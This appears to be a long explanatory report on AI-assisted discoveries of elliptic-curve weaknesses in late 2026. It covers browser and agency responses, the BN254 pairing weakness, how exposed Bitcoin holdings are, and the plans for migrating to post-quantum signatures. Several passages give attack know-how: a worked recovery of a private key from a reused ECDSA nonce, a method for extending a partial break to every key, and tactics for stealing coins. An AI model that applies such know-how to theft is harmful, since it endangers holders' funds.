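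Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the *Financial Times* that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). He said it concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency, so his confirmation is not fully independent.

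On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. They write in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers separately found weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics" while testing unreleased models. Most security flaws are programming mistakes, which a company can correct with an update. A mathematical weakness, however, affects every correct version of a system, so users have to change the system or its settings.

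The companies also write that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November. They are keeping their methods and the exact discovery dates secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, but they have good reason to believe the weaknesses exist, because several organisations with reputations to lose have vouched for them.

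### What unnamed sources report

On 7 December the *New York Times* reported that the weakness concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, the family of systems that includes Bitcoin's. According to Tangermann, the newspaper's sources said Anthropic had known of it since at least October and OpenAI had reproduced it in November. The sources described the threat as more than theoretical and said exploiting the weakness would not require a quantum computer.

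According to the same report, the weakness affects only a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography. Stone (2026) notes in *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* that this claim rests on one source, that the newspaper could not establish how severe the weakness is, and that nobody has named the curves. The phrase could refer to special curves with extra structure, which few websites use. It could also refer to ordinary curves of the usual 256-bit size, as opposed to larger ones, in which case the weakness would affect much of the web.

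The accounts also differ slightly on how OpenAI found the weakness. The companies write that they worked separately, but "reproduced" could mean that OpenAI already knew there was a weakness to find. If two laboratories reached the same result within about a month without any hint, a third could probably do it too. A hint would make OpenAI's success weaker evidence of that, although the public announcements have now given everyone else a hint.

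### P-256 and the official advice

Many people suspect that the affected curves include P-256, a NIST standard that websites use widely. Like secp256k1, it has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so Pollard's method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Their suspicion comes partly from the NSA's advice to anyone who cannot adopt post-quantum cryptography yet. Wang's *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) explains that the NSA refers them to CNSA 1.0, an approved list. The list accepts the larger curve P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, but not P-256. *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026), a website that tests other sites, interprets this as casting suspicion on P-256 and X25519, a method for agreeing on keys that uses another curve of about the same size. Constantin's *Prince* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda also saw the advice as a sign that someone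 may have broken 256-bit curves.

The list is weak evidence by itself because the NSA left P-256 off it in 2015, eleven years before the AI discoveries. The agency may simply have referred people to its existing list.

The browser makers' response is more recent evidence. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google's Chrome security team announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. The team mentions "increased urgency" but doesn't explain it.

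A certificate authority is an organisation that vouches for websites. When someone visits a bank's site, the bank's server sends a certificate containing its public key and an authority's signature. A second authority may have vouched for the first, and the browser follows this chain until it reaches an authority it already trusts. A thief who recovered the bank's private key could impersonate the bank, but one who recovered an authority's private key could create a valid certificate for any site. It therefore makes sense to replace the authorities' keys first.

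About one in four unexpired web certificates were issued under an authority with a P-256 key, according to Hurst (2026) in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most site owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal. Chrome will not check the website's own key for now, which leaves many P-256 keys in use. 钛媒体's *谷歌、火狐浏览器制造商Mozilla将弃用加密算法P-256* cites an executive at the security firm Netwrix who says that over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

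Chrome still accepts authorities with RSA keys, which suggests that Google's concern is specific to elliptic curves. By the usual count, a 2,048-bit RSA key has only about 112-bit security, compared with 128-bit for P-256, so Google would have started with RSA if it had wanted to remove the weakest keys by that measure.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also phasing out P-256 but has set no date. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes two of Mozilla's cryptographers, Dennis Jackson and John Schanck. They write that nobody has told Mozilla what the discoveries are, but they assume a "substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis", meaning an attack that runs on ordinary computers. They think it could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets from well-equipped states.

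This is compatible with the companies' assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. Nobody outside the briefings knows the real cost of an attack, but suppose for illustration that it is $100 million per key. A state might pay that to impersonate any website, while no thief would pay it to read one person's email.

NIST's curves, including P-256, come from long numbers called seeds. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where it got them, and some people suspected a hidden weakness. TWiT's *How AI Cracked the Mystery of ECDSA Curves* (2026) describes how Claude traced the seeds in under 30 minutes in October by guessing that they came from a common 1990s random-number program and simulating its output. Knowing where the seeds came from does not help anyone recover a private key.

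### Three rumours

The public evidence is against the first rumour, that AI can break RSA-2048 (RSA with 2,048-bit keys). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, may have encouraged it when he urged organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes this advice and his remark that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something". But Prince was advising people how to prepare, and he did not say that anyone had broken RSA. According to Wang, the *Financial Times* reported that the discovery does not affect RSA. The NSA's list requires RSA keys longer than 2,048 bits, but that rule also dates from 2015.

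Another rumour is that AI has found a much faster attack on elliptic curves in general. Shoup's theorem implies that any such attack on an ordinary computer would have to use the coordinates of the points. Nobody has published evidence of one that works on every curve. The NSA's acceptance of P-384 doesn't rule one out, because an attack could work on all curves and still be too slow on larger ones. For example, if the number of steps were about the fourth root of the number of points, instead of the square root, an attack would need about 2⁶⁴ steps for P-256 but 2⁹⁶ for P-384. A large organisation could carry out 2⁶⁴ steps, but 2⁹⁶ would take today's Bitcoin network about two years, even if each step were as quick as a hash.

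Wang suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since 2015, and that AI has rediscovered it. That year the NSA dropped P-256 from its list, restored RSA and advised suppliers who had not yet moved to elliptic curves not to spend much on the move. It gave the progress of quantum computing as a reason. Wang objects that quantum computers also threaten RSA, so they do not explain why the NSA was stricter with elliptic curves.

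The theory is not absurd, since IBM's designers kept differential cryptanalysis secret for years. But Wang has only circumstantial evidence, and some of it is mistaken. He writes that NIST never carried out its plan to standardise Curve25519, the curve behind X25519, but in 2023 NIST approved a signature scheme that uses an equivalent form of that curve. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new also counts against the theory, though an agency with such a secret would have had little reason to tell him.

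### Why BN254 is weaker than its size suggests

*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026), dated 6 December, reports a more specific warning about one curve, which Stone identifies as BN254. The foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, warns that today's computers can attack a system used by privacy applications. It advised users of one of these applications, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money, but said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

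BN254 has about 2²⁵⁴ points, almost as many as Bitcoin's curve, so Pollard's method would take about 2¹²⁷ steps. But its designers gave it an extra operation called a pairing, which combines two points and returns a number in a different system, a finite field. BN254 has two starting points, G and H. If pairing G with H gives g, then pairing a·G with b·H gives g raised to the power a × b.

This lets anyone check a multiplication without seeing the numbers. Suppose someone publishes 3·G, 5·H and 15·G. Pairing the first two gives g¹⁵, and so does pairing the third with H. Anyone can therefore confirm that the third hidden number is the product of the other two. Tornado Cash uses a much longer version of this check to let users prove that they made one of the deposits in a shared pool without revealing which one.

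An attacker can use the pairing too. Pairing a public key k·G with H gives gᵏ, which moves the problem of finding k from the curve into the finite field, where structural attacks related to the number field sieve work. Each element of BN254's field consists of 12 numbers of 254 bits, or 3,048 bits in all, which the designers expected to be enough for 128-bit security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu found a better sieve for fields of this kind, and later estimates put BN254's security at about 100 bits.

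For most other curves, pairings are useless to an attacker because the field is far too large. The small curve with 31 points from the earlier example would require a field with 43³⁰ elements, or about 10⁴⁹. For secp256k1, a single element would consist of about 1.9 × 10⁷⁶ numbers instead of 12, so no computer could store one.

| Curve | Main use | Steps for Pollard's method | Pairing useful to an attacker? | Public position on 8 December 2026 |
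|---|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | Privacy applications on Ethereum | 2¹²⁷ | Yes | The Ethereum Foundation says today's computers can attack it |
| P-256 | Website certificates | 2¹²⁸ | No | Chrome will reject authorities that use it |
| Curve25519 | Agreeing on keys for web connections | 2¹²⁶ | No | Google recommends combining it with ML-KEM |
| secp256k1 | Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | 2¹²⁸ | No | No laboratory or agency has said it is affected |
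| P-384 | Sensitive government networks | 2¹⁹² | No | The NSA accepts it for the time being |

An attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem on BN254 might not need any user's key to steal money from Tornado Cash. Its proofs depend on public points whose multipliers nobody is supposed to know. Anyone who recovered those multipliers could forge proofs of deposits and withdraw other people's money, which explains the foundation's urgent advice.

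The claim that BN254 is broken rests on one organisation's word, so Stone overstates it by listing BN254 as "confirmed broken". The published estimates do not support the claim either. At 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an attack would take today's Bitcoin network about 34 years, even if each step were as quick as a hash. The foundation's warning therefore implies a better attack than those behind the published estimates. Nobody has publicly said whether this is the attack that Anthropic and OpenAI found, though BN254 would fit the description of a "weaker version".

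### Moving to new systems sooner

| Organisation | Plan | Date | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Reject authorities with P-256 keys | 15 March 2027 | None |
| Cloudflare | Be ready to issue a new kind of certificate | End of March 2027 | None given |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography | First half of 2027 | "Several years out" |
| Cloudflare | Complete its own move | End of 2027 | 2029 |
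| Mozilla | Phase out P-256 certificates | None | None |

A web connection uses public-key cryptography for two jobs, and its replacement is much further along for the first, in which the browser and the server agree on a secret key. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use a post-quantum method to do so. Key agreement is the more urgent job to upgrade because eavesdroppers may already be recording traffic to decrypt later.

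The second job is proving who owns the website, which those connections still do with older certificates. A forged certificate works only while browsers accept that kind, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking the system after everyone has switched.

The new certificates are harder to introduce because post-quantum signatures are large. A signature with the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and one connection needs several signatures. Chrome and Cloudflare plan to use Merkle tree certificates instead. An authority arranges the hashes of many certificates in a tree and signs only the top hash. Each site shows the few hashes that link its certificate to that signature. For a million certificates, this takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

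Chrome's March deadline is therefore a temporary measure. It will move authorities from one older system to another (P-384 or RSA), and a quantum computer could eventually break either.

### The pause in AI cryptography research

The US government has also tried to slow the search for further weaknesses. On 6 December, Reuters reported from two unnamed sources that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research had nearly stopped in November.

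The same sources said the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules, under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. According to Tangermann, the NSA told the *New York Times* that it was working with the laboratories on defence, not "slowing down advances in technology".

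The main argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that does not exist. Mowshowitz quotes a report by the news site Axios that US intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks a pause could gain a few months to a year or two.

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define pseudorandom functions in 1984, argues against slowing research. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her 4 December article in *Fortune* for the point that adversaries will make similar discoveries even if legitimate researchers slow down. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control the use and export of encryption in the 1990s and failed.

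This dispute depends heavily on how far other countries' models lag behind. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates of 90 days for Chinese models. Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects openly available Chinese models to make such discoveries six to nine months later, and Mowshowitz expects about a year. If Anthropic found the weakness in mid-October, the 90 days would end in January 2027, Carter's range would run from April to July, and Mowshowitz's year would end around October. If the lag is 90 days, an adversary could have the attack before any of the new migration dates. If it is a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have moved their own systems, but Cloudflare would not have finished.

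But these dates are a reason to keep a known attack secret, not to stop searching for others. Secrecy gives people time to replace a system that researchers know is weak. If the search paused, people wouldn't know which other systems to replace, and Mowshowitz warns that better models will make attacks on those systems easier to find in the meantime. Researchers also wouldn't learn which systems withstand a serious AI search. Altman adds that designing new cryptography involves looking for attacks, which may also work on older systems, so it is hard to restrict one kind of work without slowing the other.

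The NSA has proposed that it see findings first. An early warning would help it protect US networks, but it could also use a new attack to eavesdrop before anyone else could prepare. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers risked losing access to their own work if the government classified it. There is a strong case for keeping existing attacks secret for a while, but a weaker one for a long pause in the search, because a pause depends on rivals being slow and gives up information that defenders need.

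### What the disclosures mean for the three views

The argument from arithmetic is now weaker. It assumes that attackers have no method much better than Pollard's, which is false for at least some elliptic curves if the *New York Times*' sources are right. The argument is still strong for hash functions, which nobody has linked to these weaknesses.

There is now confirmed evidence that a trained model can find an attack unknown to human experts. Even if Wang is right about the NSA, the agency's secret would not have been in a model's public training data. But because the methods are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the companies' researchers contributed or how much the attack differs from published ideas.

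The view that better mathematics could remove the hardness cryptography relies on gains the most support, because its supporters predicted that AI would find weaknesses in trusted systems. How much support it gains depends on which curves are affected. An attack limited to BN254 would further lower a security estimate that has been falling since 2016, while a practical break of P-256 would overturn about forty years of confidence in ordinary elliptic curves.

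The reported dates also make the lack of public reports less reassuring. If the newspaper's sources are right, Anthropic already had evidence of a weakness in October, when Lindell said there was none.

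## Whether an AI could take coins from a Bitcoin address

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said whether the reported elliptic-curve weakness extends to secp256k1. If an AI found a practical attack on that curve, a thief could immediately target about a third of all bitcoins, because the ledger already shows their public keys. To take the rest, the thief would also have to reverse the hashes in an address or recover a private key in the few minutes before a payment goes through.

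### Which coins show their public keys

In 2009 and 2010 Bitcoin's software usually paid miners by writing their full public keys into the ledger, a format called pay-to-public-key. Most of the coins that researchers attribute to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, are still in that form. Later addresses show only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from them, so the key is also visible for coins left at a reused address.

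Taproot addresses, introduced in 2021, also reveal a public key. The wallet starts with a public key P, computes a number t by hashing P with any extra spending conditions, and publishes Q = P + t·G. Anyone who finds the private key for Q can spend the coins.

Stone cites the analytics firm Glassnode, which counted about 6.26 million bitcoins with visible public keys in October 2026, or 31 per cent of the supply. The split in the table is approximate because it combines that total with 2025 counts for the first and third rows.

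| Where the coins are | What the ledger shows | Bitcoins | What a thief must defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pay-to-public-key outputs | Public key | 1.7 million | The curve |
| Addresses that have already made a payment | Public key | 4.4 million | The curve |
| Taproot outputs | Adjusted public key | 0.15 million | The curve |
| Addresses that have never made a payment | Hash | 13.8 million | The hashes and the curve, or the curve within minutes |

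Geoff Kendrick, an analyst at Standard Chartered, thinks the danger is to old-fashioned wallets rather than to the blockchain itself, according to AsiaOne's *Bitcoin steadies above near-3-year low, but worries over AI risks persist* (2026). But the exposed address formats include Taproot, the newest, and most of the exposed coins are at addresses that their owners reused, including some that belong to exchanges.

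The last row also slightly understates the risk, because a public key can leak without appearing on Bitcoin's ledger, for example if the owner gives it to a wallet service or uses the same key on another blockchain.

### How much a smaller exponent would help

On a curve with about 2²⁵⁶ points, Pollard's square-root method takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed only the cube root of the number of points would take about 2⁸⁵ steps. Nobody has published such an attack, but the table estimates how long it and two other hypothetical attacks would take. The estimates ignore constant factors and use two speeds. The first is the Bitcoin network's rate of about 10²¹ hashes per second, counting each hash as one step. The second is 10¹⁵ steps per second, which 100,000 graphics processors would reach if each took ten billion steps on the curve per second.

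| Steps needed | Number | At the network's hash rate | With 100,000 graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (Pollard) | 2¹²⁸ | 10 billion years | 10¹⁶ years |
| Two-fifths power | 2¹⁰²·⁴ | 200 years | 210 million years |
| Cube root | 2⁸⁵·³ | 13 hours | 1,500 years |
| Fourth root | 2⁶⁴ | 0.02 seconds | 5 hours |

The same cube-root attack takes less than a day at the faster speed and 1,500 years at the slower one. Hash rates overstate an attacker's speed because mining chips can't add points on a curve, even if the attacker controls every chip in the world. Each addition takes several multiplications of 256-bit numbers, with a remainder computed after each. A new attack might also need a huge amount of memory, or a final stage that is hard to divide among machines, as the number field sieve does.

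A government could also overcome the slower speed by building chips for curve arithmetic. If the chips made the cluster a thousand times faster, the cube-root attack would take about eighteen months per key. That would be too slow for most thefts, but some exchange addresses have held more than 100,000 bitcoins, worth nearly $5 billion at the price in early December 2026.

### The minutes before a payment confirms

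When Alice first spends from a hashed address, she broadcasts her public key and signature to the network, then waits for a miner to include the payment in a block. A thief who recovers her private key during that wait can sign a payment of the same coins to himself and offer the miners a higher fee.

Blocks arrive at random, on average every ten minutes. If Alice's payment goes into the next block, a thief who needs one minute has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing before that block arrives. The chance is 37 per cent for a thief who needs ten minutes and 0.25 per cent for one who needs an hour. A thief who needs a day has almost no chance, unless Alice offered such a low fee that her payment is still waiting.

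A break as Justin Drake defines it, recovering a key in about a week, therefore seems to leave hashed addresses safe. But the first key may take far longer than later ones. In 2015 researchers attacked discrete logarithms among whole numbers, using a 512-bit prime that many servers shared. They spent a week preparing, and could then recover each new key in about a minute. All Bitcoin users share one curve, so a thief could prepare in the same way if a suitable attack existed.

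A generic attack of this kind exists but is useless at Bitcoin's key size. It reduces the work for each key to about 2⁸⁵ steps, but only after about 2¹⁷¹ steps of preparation.

Alice could avoid the race by sending her payment privately to a miner she trusts, though she would then depend on that miner's honesty.

### Getting past the hashes

A thief has to work backwards to open an address that has never made a payment. The first step is to find a 256-bit string that RIPEMD-160 turns into the 160-bit hash in the address. About 63 per cent of such strings are the SHA-256 hash of some valid public key, so one or two strings will usually be enough. The thief then has to reverse SHA-256 to find that public key, and solve the discrete logarithm problem to get a private key from it. *Bitcoin (BTC)’s Two Cryptographic Layers Could Buy Time if AI Threatens Them* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an argument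 by Joe Burnett of the investment firm Strive that most bitcoins have two independent protections, so a failure of one would not expose everything at once. He is right about the 69 per cent of coins whose public keys are still hidden.

Both hashes scramble their input in many small steps, and cryptanalysts measure progress by how many steps an attack can handle.

| Hash function | Steps in full | Steps for which people have found collisions | Best published attack that reverses it |
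|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 64 | 31 (2024) | 45 steps, in 2²⁵⁵·⁵ tries instead of 2²⁵⁶ |
| RIPEMD-160 | 80 | 40 (2023) | Fewer than half the steps, with a small saving |

The third column concerns collisions, which are easier to find than a match for an existing hash. Yingxin Li, Fukang Liu and Gaoli Wang found the RIPEMD-160 collision in 16 hours on 115 processor threads. They used solvers rather than language models. Solvers are programs that search for values satisfying a long list of logical conditions. An attack that reverses 45 steps of SHA-256 but saves only 30 per cent of the work would not help a thief even if it covered all 64 steps.

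No work that AI companies published in 2025 or 2026 describes an attack on either function. After Anthropic published its lattice papers, the exchange Coinbase pointed out that they affect neither Bitcoin's present signatures nor the hash-based ones that developers are considering (Tangermann, 2026, *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis applies to hashes in principle, because "find an input with this hash" can be written as a satisfiability problem. But that formula would have at most a few million variables and clauses, and OpenAI's algorithm needs at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ of them before it does better than trying every possibility.

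Hashes will probably resist attack better than curves, partly because public keys on a curve are related in a way that helps attackers. Adding G to Alice's public key, for example, produces the public key for k + 1. Suppose an AI found a method that worked for only one public key in a million. A thief could pick a random number r, add r·G to Alice's public key, try the method on the result and repeat with a new r. After about a million attempts it would work, and subtracting r from the answer would give Alice's private key. A method that breaks a small fraction of keys can therefore be used to break any of them. Nobody knows a similar way to turn one SHA-256 hash into the hash of a related input. Designers can also strengthen a hash by adding steps, whereas the only comparable way to strengthen a curve is to make it larger.

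None of this proves that SHA-256 is secure. It comes from the same family of designs as MD5 and SHA-1, and an AI might notice a regularity that people have missed.

Ordinary collisions do matter for one type of address. Some addresses that several people control together contain a 160-bit hash of the spending rules. A dishonest partner helping to set one up could look for two sets of rules with the same hash, one fair and one that pays only the partner. This takes about 2⁸⁰ steps, which is about 20 minutes at the network's hash rate or 38 years at the slower speed in the table above. Bitcoin's developers introduced a version with a 256-bit hash in 2017 for this reason. The attack works only while the partners are creating the address, so a stranger cannot use it on an existing one.

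### Thefts that leave the curve intact

People often steal cryptocurrency without solving a discrete logarithm. AsiaOne cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that hackers have taken more than $22.3 billion since 2021. A thief can copy a private key from a laptop, or trick its owner into typing it into a fake website, without breaking secp256k1.

A less obvious way to take coins is to guess private keys made from weak random numbers. In December 2020 someone took about 127,000 bitcoins from wallets belonging to LuBian, a mining pool. LuBian's software appears to have produced private keys from only 32 random bits. That allows about 4.3 billion keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

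Signatures can also leak a private key. Each signature should use a new secret number n, but in 2013 a fault in Android's random-number generator led some Bitcoin wallets to use the same n twice. On the small curve with 31 points, Alice's private key was 20. Each of her signatures consists of r, the x-coordinate of n·G, and s = (z + 20r)/n, where z is a number computed from the message. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 31.

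Suppose Alice uses n = 2 for two messages with z = 5 and z = 9. Both signatures have r = 7, so anyone who looks can tell that she reused n. The values of s are 26 and 28. The values of z differ by 4 and those of s by 2, so n must be 4/2 = 2. The thief then computes the private key as (26 × 2 − 5)/7, which is 20 in this arithmetic. The same operations work on full-size keys.

Cryptographers don't count such thefts as breaks of the curve, because they only work against faulty wallets. An AI that is good at finding software faults could take coins this way even if secp256k1 is secure, and on present evidence this is more likely than an AI breaking the curve with new mathematics. Stone also warns that fake offers to "migrate" people's coins are a bigger risk to ordinary holders than the reported weakness.

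### Coins that have never moved

Many Bitcoin holders treat Nakamoto's coins as an alarm, because they think the coins would be gone if anyone could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve cryptography. Researchers attribute about 1.1 million bitcoins to Nakamoto, worth about $50 billion in early December 2026, and most of their public keys have been on the ledger since 2009 or 2010.

The argument rules out a cheap, widely known attack, because at least one person would have used it and people would have noticed. It is much weaker against an expensive attack. Nakamoto's coins are spread over about 22,000 keys, each holding 50 bitcoins worth roughly $2.4 million. Someone who had to spend $100 million on each key would lose money on every one and would attack an exchange's address instead. Pollard's method gets cheaper per key in bulk, since 22,000 keys take only about 150 times as long as one, but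 at that price the whole job would still cost $15 billion.

An attacker might also choose to wait. Moving Nakamoto's coins would alert everyone, and the price would probably collapse before the thief could sell many of them. A more careful thief would take coins from obscure old addresses, where a theft would look like the owner returning. In July 2025 an early investor moved 80,000 bitcoins that had been untouched since 2011. The ledger shows only that someone had the right keys, not how they got them. An intelligence agency would have even more reason to keep quiet, because it could use the same kind of attack to impersonate websites or read messages.

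Some thieves might want publicity. Stone quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who imagines an attacker emptying Nakamoto's wallet, betting on a fall in the price and then announcing the theft. This attacker would profit from the panic that would deter a thief who had to sell the coins. An untouched wallet is therefore some evidence that no such attacker exists, though the scheme would require placing very large bets without being traced.

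Events in autumn 2026 revealed another gap in the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and they told the US government. Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, quotes their explanation that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". A company like that would leave Nakamoto's coins alone even if it could take them, so outsiders cannot tell from the coins what the leading laboratories can do.

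Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody can break the curve. If there is a 95 per cent chance that anyone with that ability would have taken the coins by now, the fact that the coins are still there should lower the estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If that chance is only 10 per cent, because those most likely to have the ability are laboratories and governments, the estimate should fall only to 1.8 per cent.

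The puzzle coins are a better public gauge. In 2015 an anonymous user put bitcoins at a series of addresses whose private keys lie in steadily larger ranges, and later revealed some of the public keys. In 2024 a solver opened the address with a 130-bit range using a relative of Pollard's method, which needs about 2⁶⁵ steps for a range of that size. If someone suddenly opened an address with a much larger range, that would suggest a new attack, though someone who had one could still keep it secret by leaving the coins alone.

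### The fall in the price

Bitcoin lost almost 14 per cent of its value on 3 December, the day after the US agencies urged people to replace their encryption, as BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports. That weekend it fell to $40,952.89, its lowest since January 2024, before recovering to about $48,000 on Monday. It had peaked above $125,000 in October 2025, according to Digital Journal's *Encryption fears* (2026).

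Bitcoin's price is a poor measure of the danger. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) puts the weekend's low at about half the price on 4 November, which implies an earlier price of about $82,000. Bitcoin had already fallen to roughly $60,000 before the warning, so slightly more than half of the drop preceded it. Mawson (2026), in *Bitcoin buckles as AI rattles encryption*, lists other causes, including a $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in October, uncertainty about US regulation and the prospect of higher interest rates. Investors also knew no more than anyone else about which systems the discoveries affect.

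Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, called Bitcoin's price a "prediction market" on whether developers will upgrade Bitcoin before quantum computers arrive. But the price also reflects interest rates, thefts and investors' guesses about one another, whereas a prediction market pays out on a single question.

EconoTimes' *Conditional AI Breakthrough Could Challenge Bitcoin Cryptography* (2026) reports that Adam Back, who runs the technology company Blockstream, dismissed an article about a possible AI attack as one more announcement of Bitcoin's death. Other well-known Bitcoin developers pointed out that Bitcoin had survived halts, splits in the ledger and many earlier predictions of failure. Back is right that nobody has shown a break in Bitcoin's cryptography. But Bitcoin survived those earlier troubles because people could fix the software. A thief who could sign as the owner would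 leave nothing in the software to fix, and the stolen coins would be gone before any repair.

### New signatures

On 3 December nine Bitcoin developers, including Pieter Wuille, made post-quantum signatures their top priority. According to CoinLab's *Nine Bitcoin developers make post-quantum signatures top priority* (2026), they promise to draft a signature scheme, a way to use it in Bitcoin's scripting language, and at least one new type of output by the end of January 2027. The developers write that they know of no concrete attack and have no secret information. CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026) reports that a group of companies including those three will pay for work on the proposals and help review and test them.

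An earlier draft, BIP-360, would create an output similar to Taproot's but with only a hash on the ledger, hiding the public key until the owner spends the coins. It would not protect a payment waiting for confirmation. Protecting that payment would require a signature that a fast attack on the curve cannot forge.

Hash-based signatures are the most cautious choice because their security depends only on the hash function. In Lamport's original scheme, Alice picks 512 random strings in 256 pairs and publishes the hash of each string. To sign a 256-bit message, she reveals one string from each pair, the first if the corresponding bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. To change even one bit, a forger would have to find an input that matches the hash of a string Alice never revealed. She can use each set of strings only once. A signature takes 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 for a Taproot signature.

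Modern versions allow many signatures from one key, but the smallest signature in NIST's standard takes 7,856 bytes. Even though Bitcoin counts signature data at a quarter of its size, a block that now holds about 7,000 simple payments would hold fewer than 500 with these signatures. Developers are therefore looking at schemes with smaller signatures that restrict how often or how freely a wallet can sign. Lattice signatures are shorter, but Anthropic's algorithm has made people less confident in them.

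Moving everyone's coins would take time even after the developers agree on an upgrade. Bitcoin has roughly 170 million unspent outputs, and spending each one takes about 68 bytes of block space, so moving them all would take about 80 days even if blocks carried nothing else. Adoption may take longer, because no one can order users to install an upgrade. Inquisitr reports that Standard Chartered cited this decentralized governance as a reason for caution when it halved its forecast for Bitcoin's price at the end of 2027 to $100,000.

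Owners who have died or lost their keys will never move their coins. In 2025, Jameson Lopp and others proposed that the network stop people from sending coins to old types of address, then stop accepting the old signatures two years later. They argue that otherwise whoever first breaks the curve will collect the lost coins. The Bitcoin investor Michael Saylor rejects a freeze, according to *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026). Opponents usually object that a network that can cancel one group's coins can cancel anyone's, and that some of the owners may just be slow to move their coins.

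A freeze with a published deadline would also give a patient attacker a reason to act. Without a deadline, anyone who had secretly broken the curve could wait, because lost coins with visible keys stay available indefinitely unless a rival takes them first. A deadline would force the attacker to take the coins before it passed or lose the chance. If the coins still hadn't moved by then, that would be much stronger evidence that nobody had broken the curve than the fact that they haven't moved since 2009.

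## What the results show about going beyond training

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are better evidence of how far a model can go beyond its training than the secret attacks on cryptography, because experts can compare the proofs with earlier work.

### Three senses of going beyond training

In the weakest sense, a model goes beyond its training when it produces a correct result that wasn't in its training data. Even a trivial result can meet this standard. The product of two random 30-digit numbers probably isn't in any book, but calculating it is routine. A new result is more interesting if capable people have looked for it and failed.

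A model goes beyond its training in a stronger sense when it combines known methods in a way that nobody has tried. Pierre Wantzel did this in 1837, when he settled an ancient question in geometry by using algebra to prove that a ruler and compass cannot divide every angle into three equal parts. Dividing a 60-degree angle this way requires a solution of 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. A ruler and compass can produce only lengths that come from repeated square roots, and none of the equation's solutions do.

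A model goes beyond its training in the strongest sense when it introduces a new concept or construction. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer studied number systems in which a number can split into irreducible factors in more than one way. In one such system, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Kummer invented a new concept, "ideal numbers", that made the factorization unique again.

Every construction has older parts, so people can disagree about whether it is an invention or a combination of existing ideas. One practical sign of a new concept is that mathematicians name it and use it on other problems, as they did with Kummer's.

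### Old methods in new combinations

All the major proofs of 2026 go beyond training in the weakest sense, because nobody had published a solution that a model could have read. The only doubt is whether unpublished hints helped, as in the dispute over Navier–Stokes.

Mathematicians describe several of the proofs as new combinations of existing ideas. One is OpenAI's disproof in May of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, part of the model's advantage was that it looked for a counterexample.

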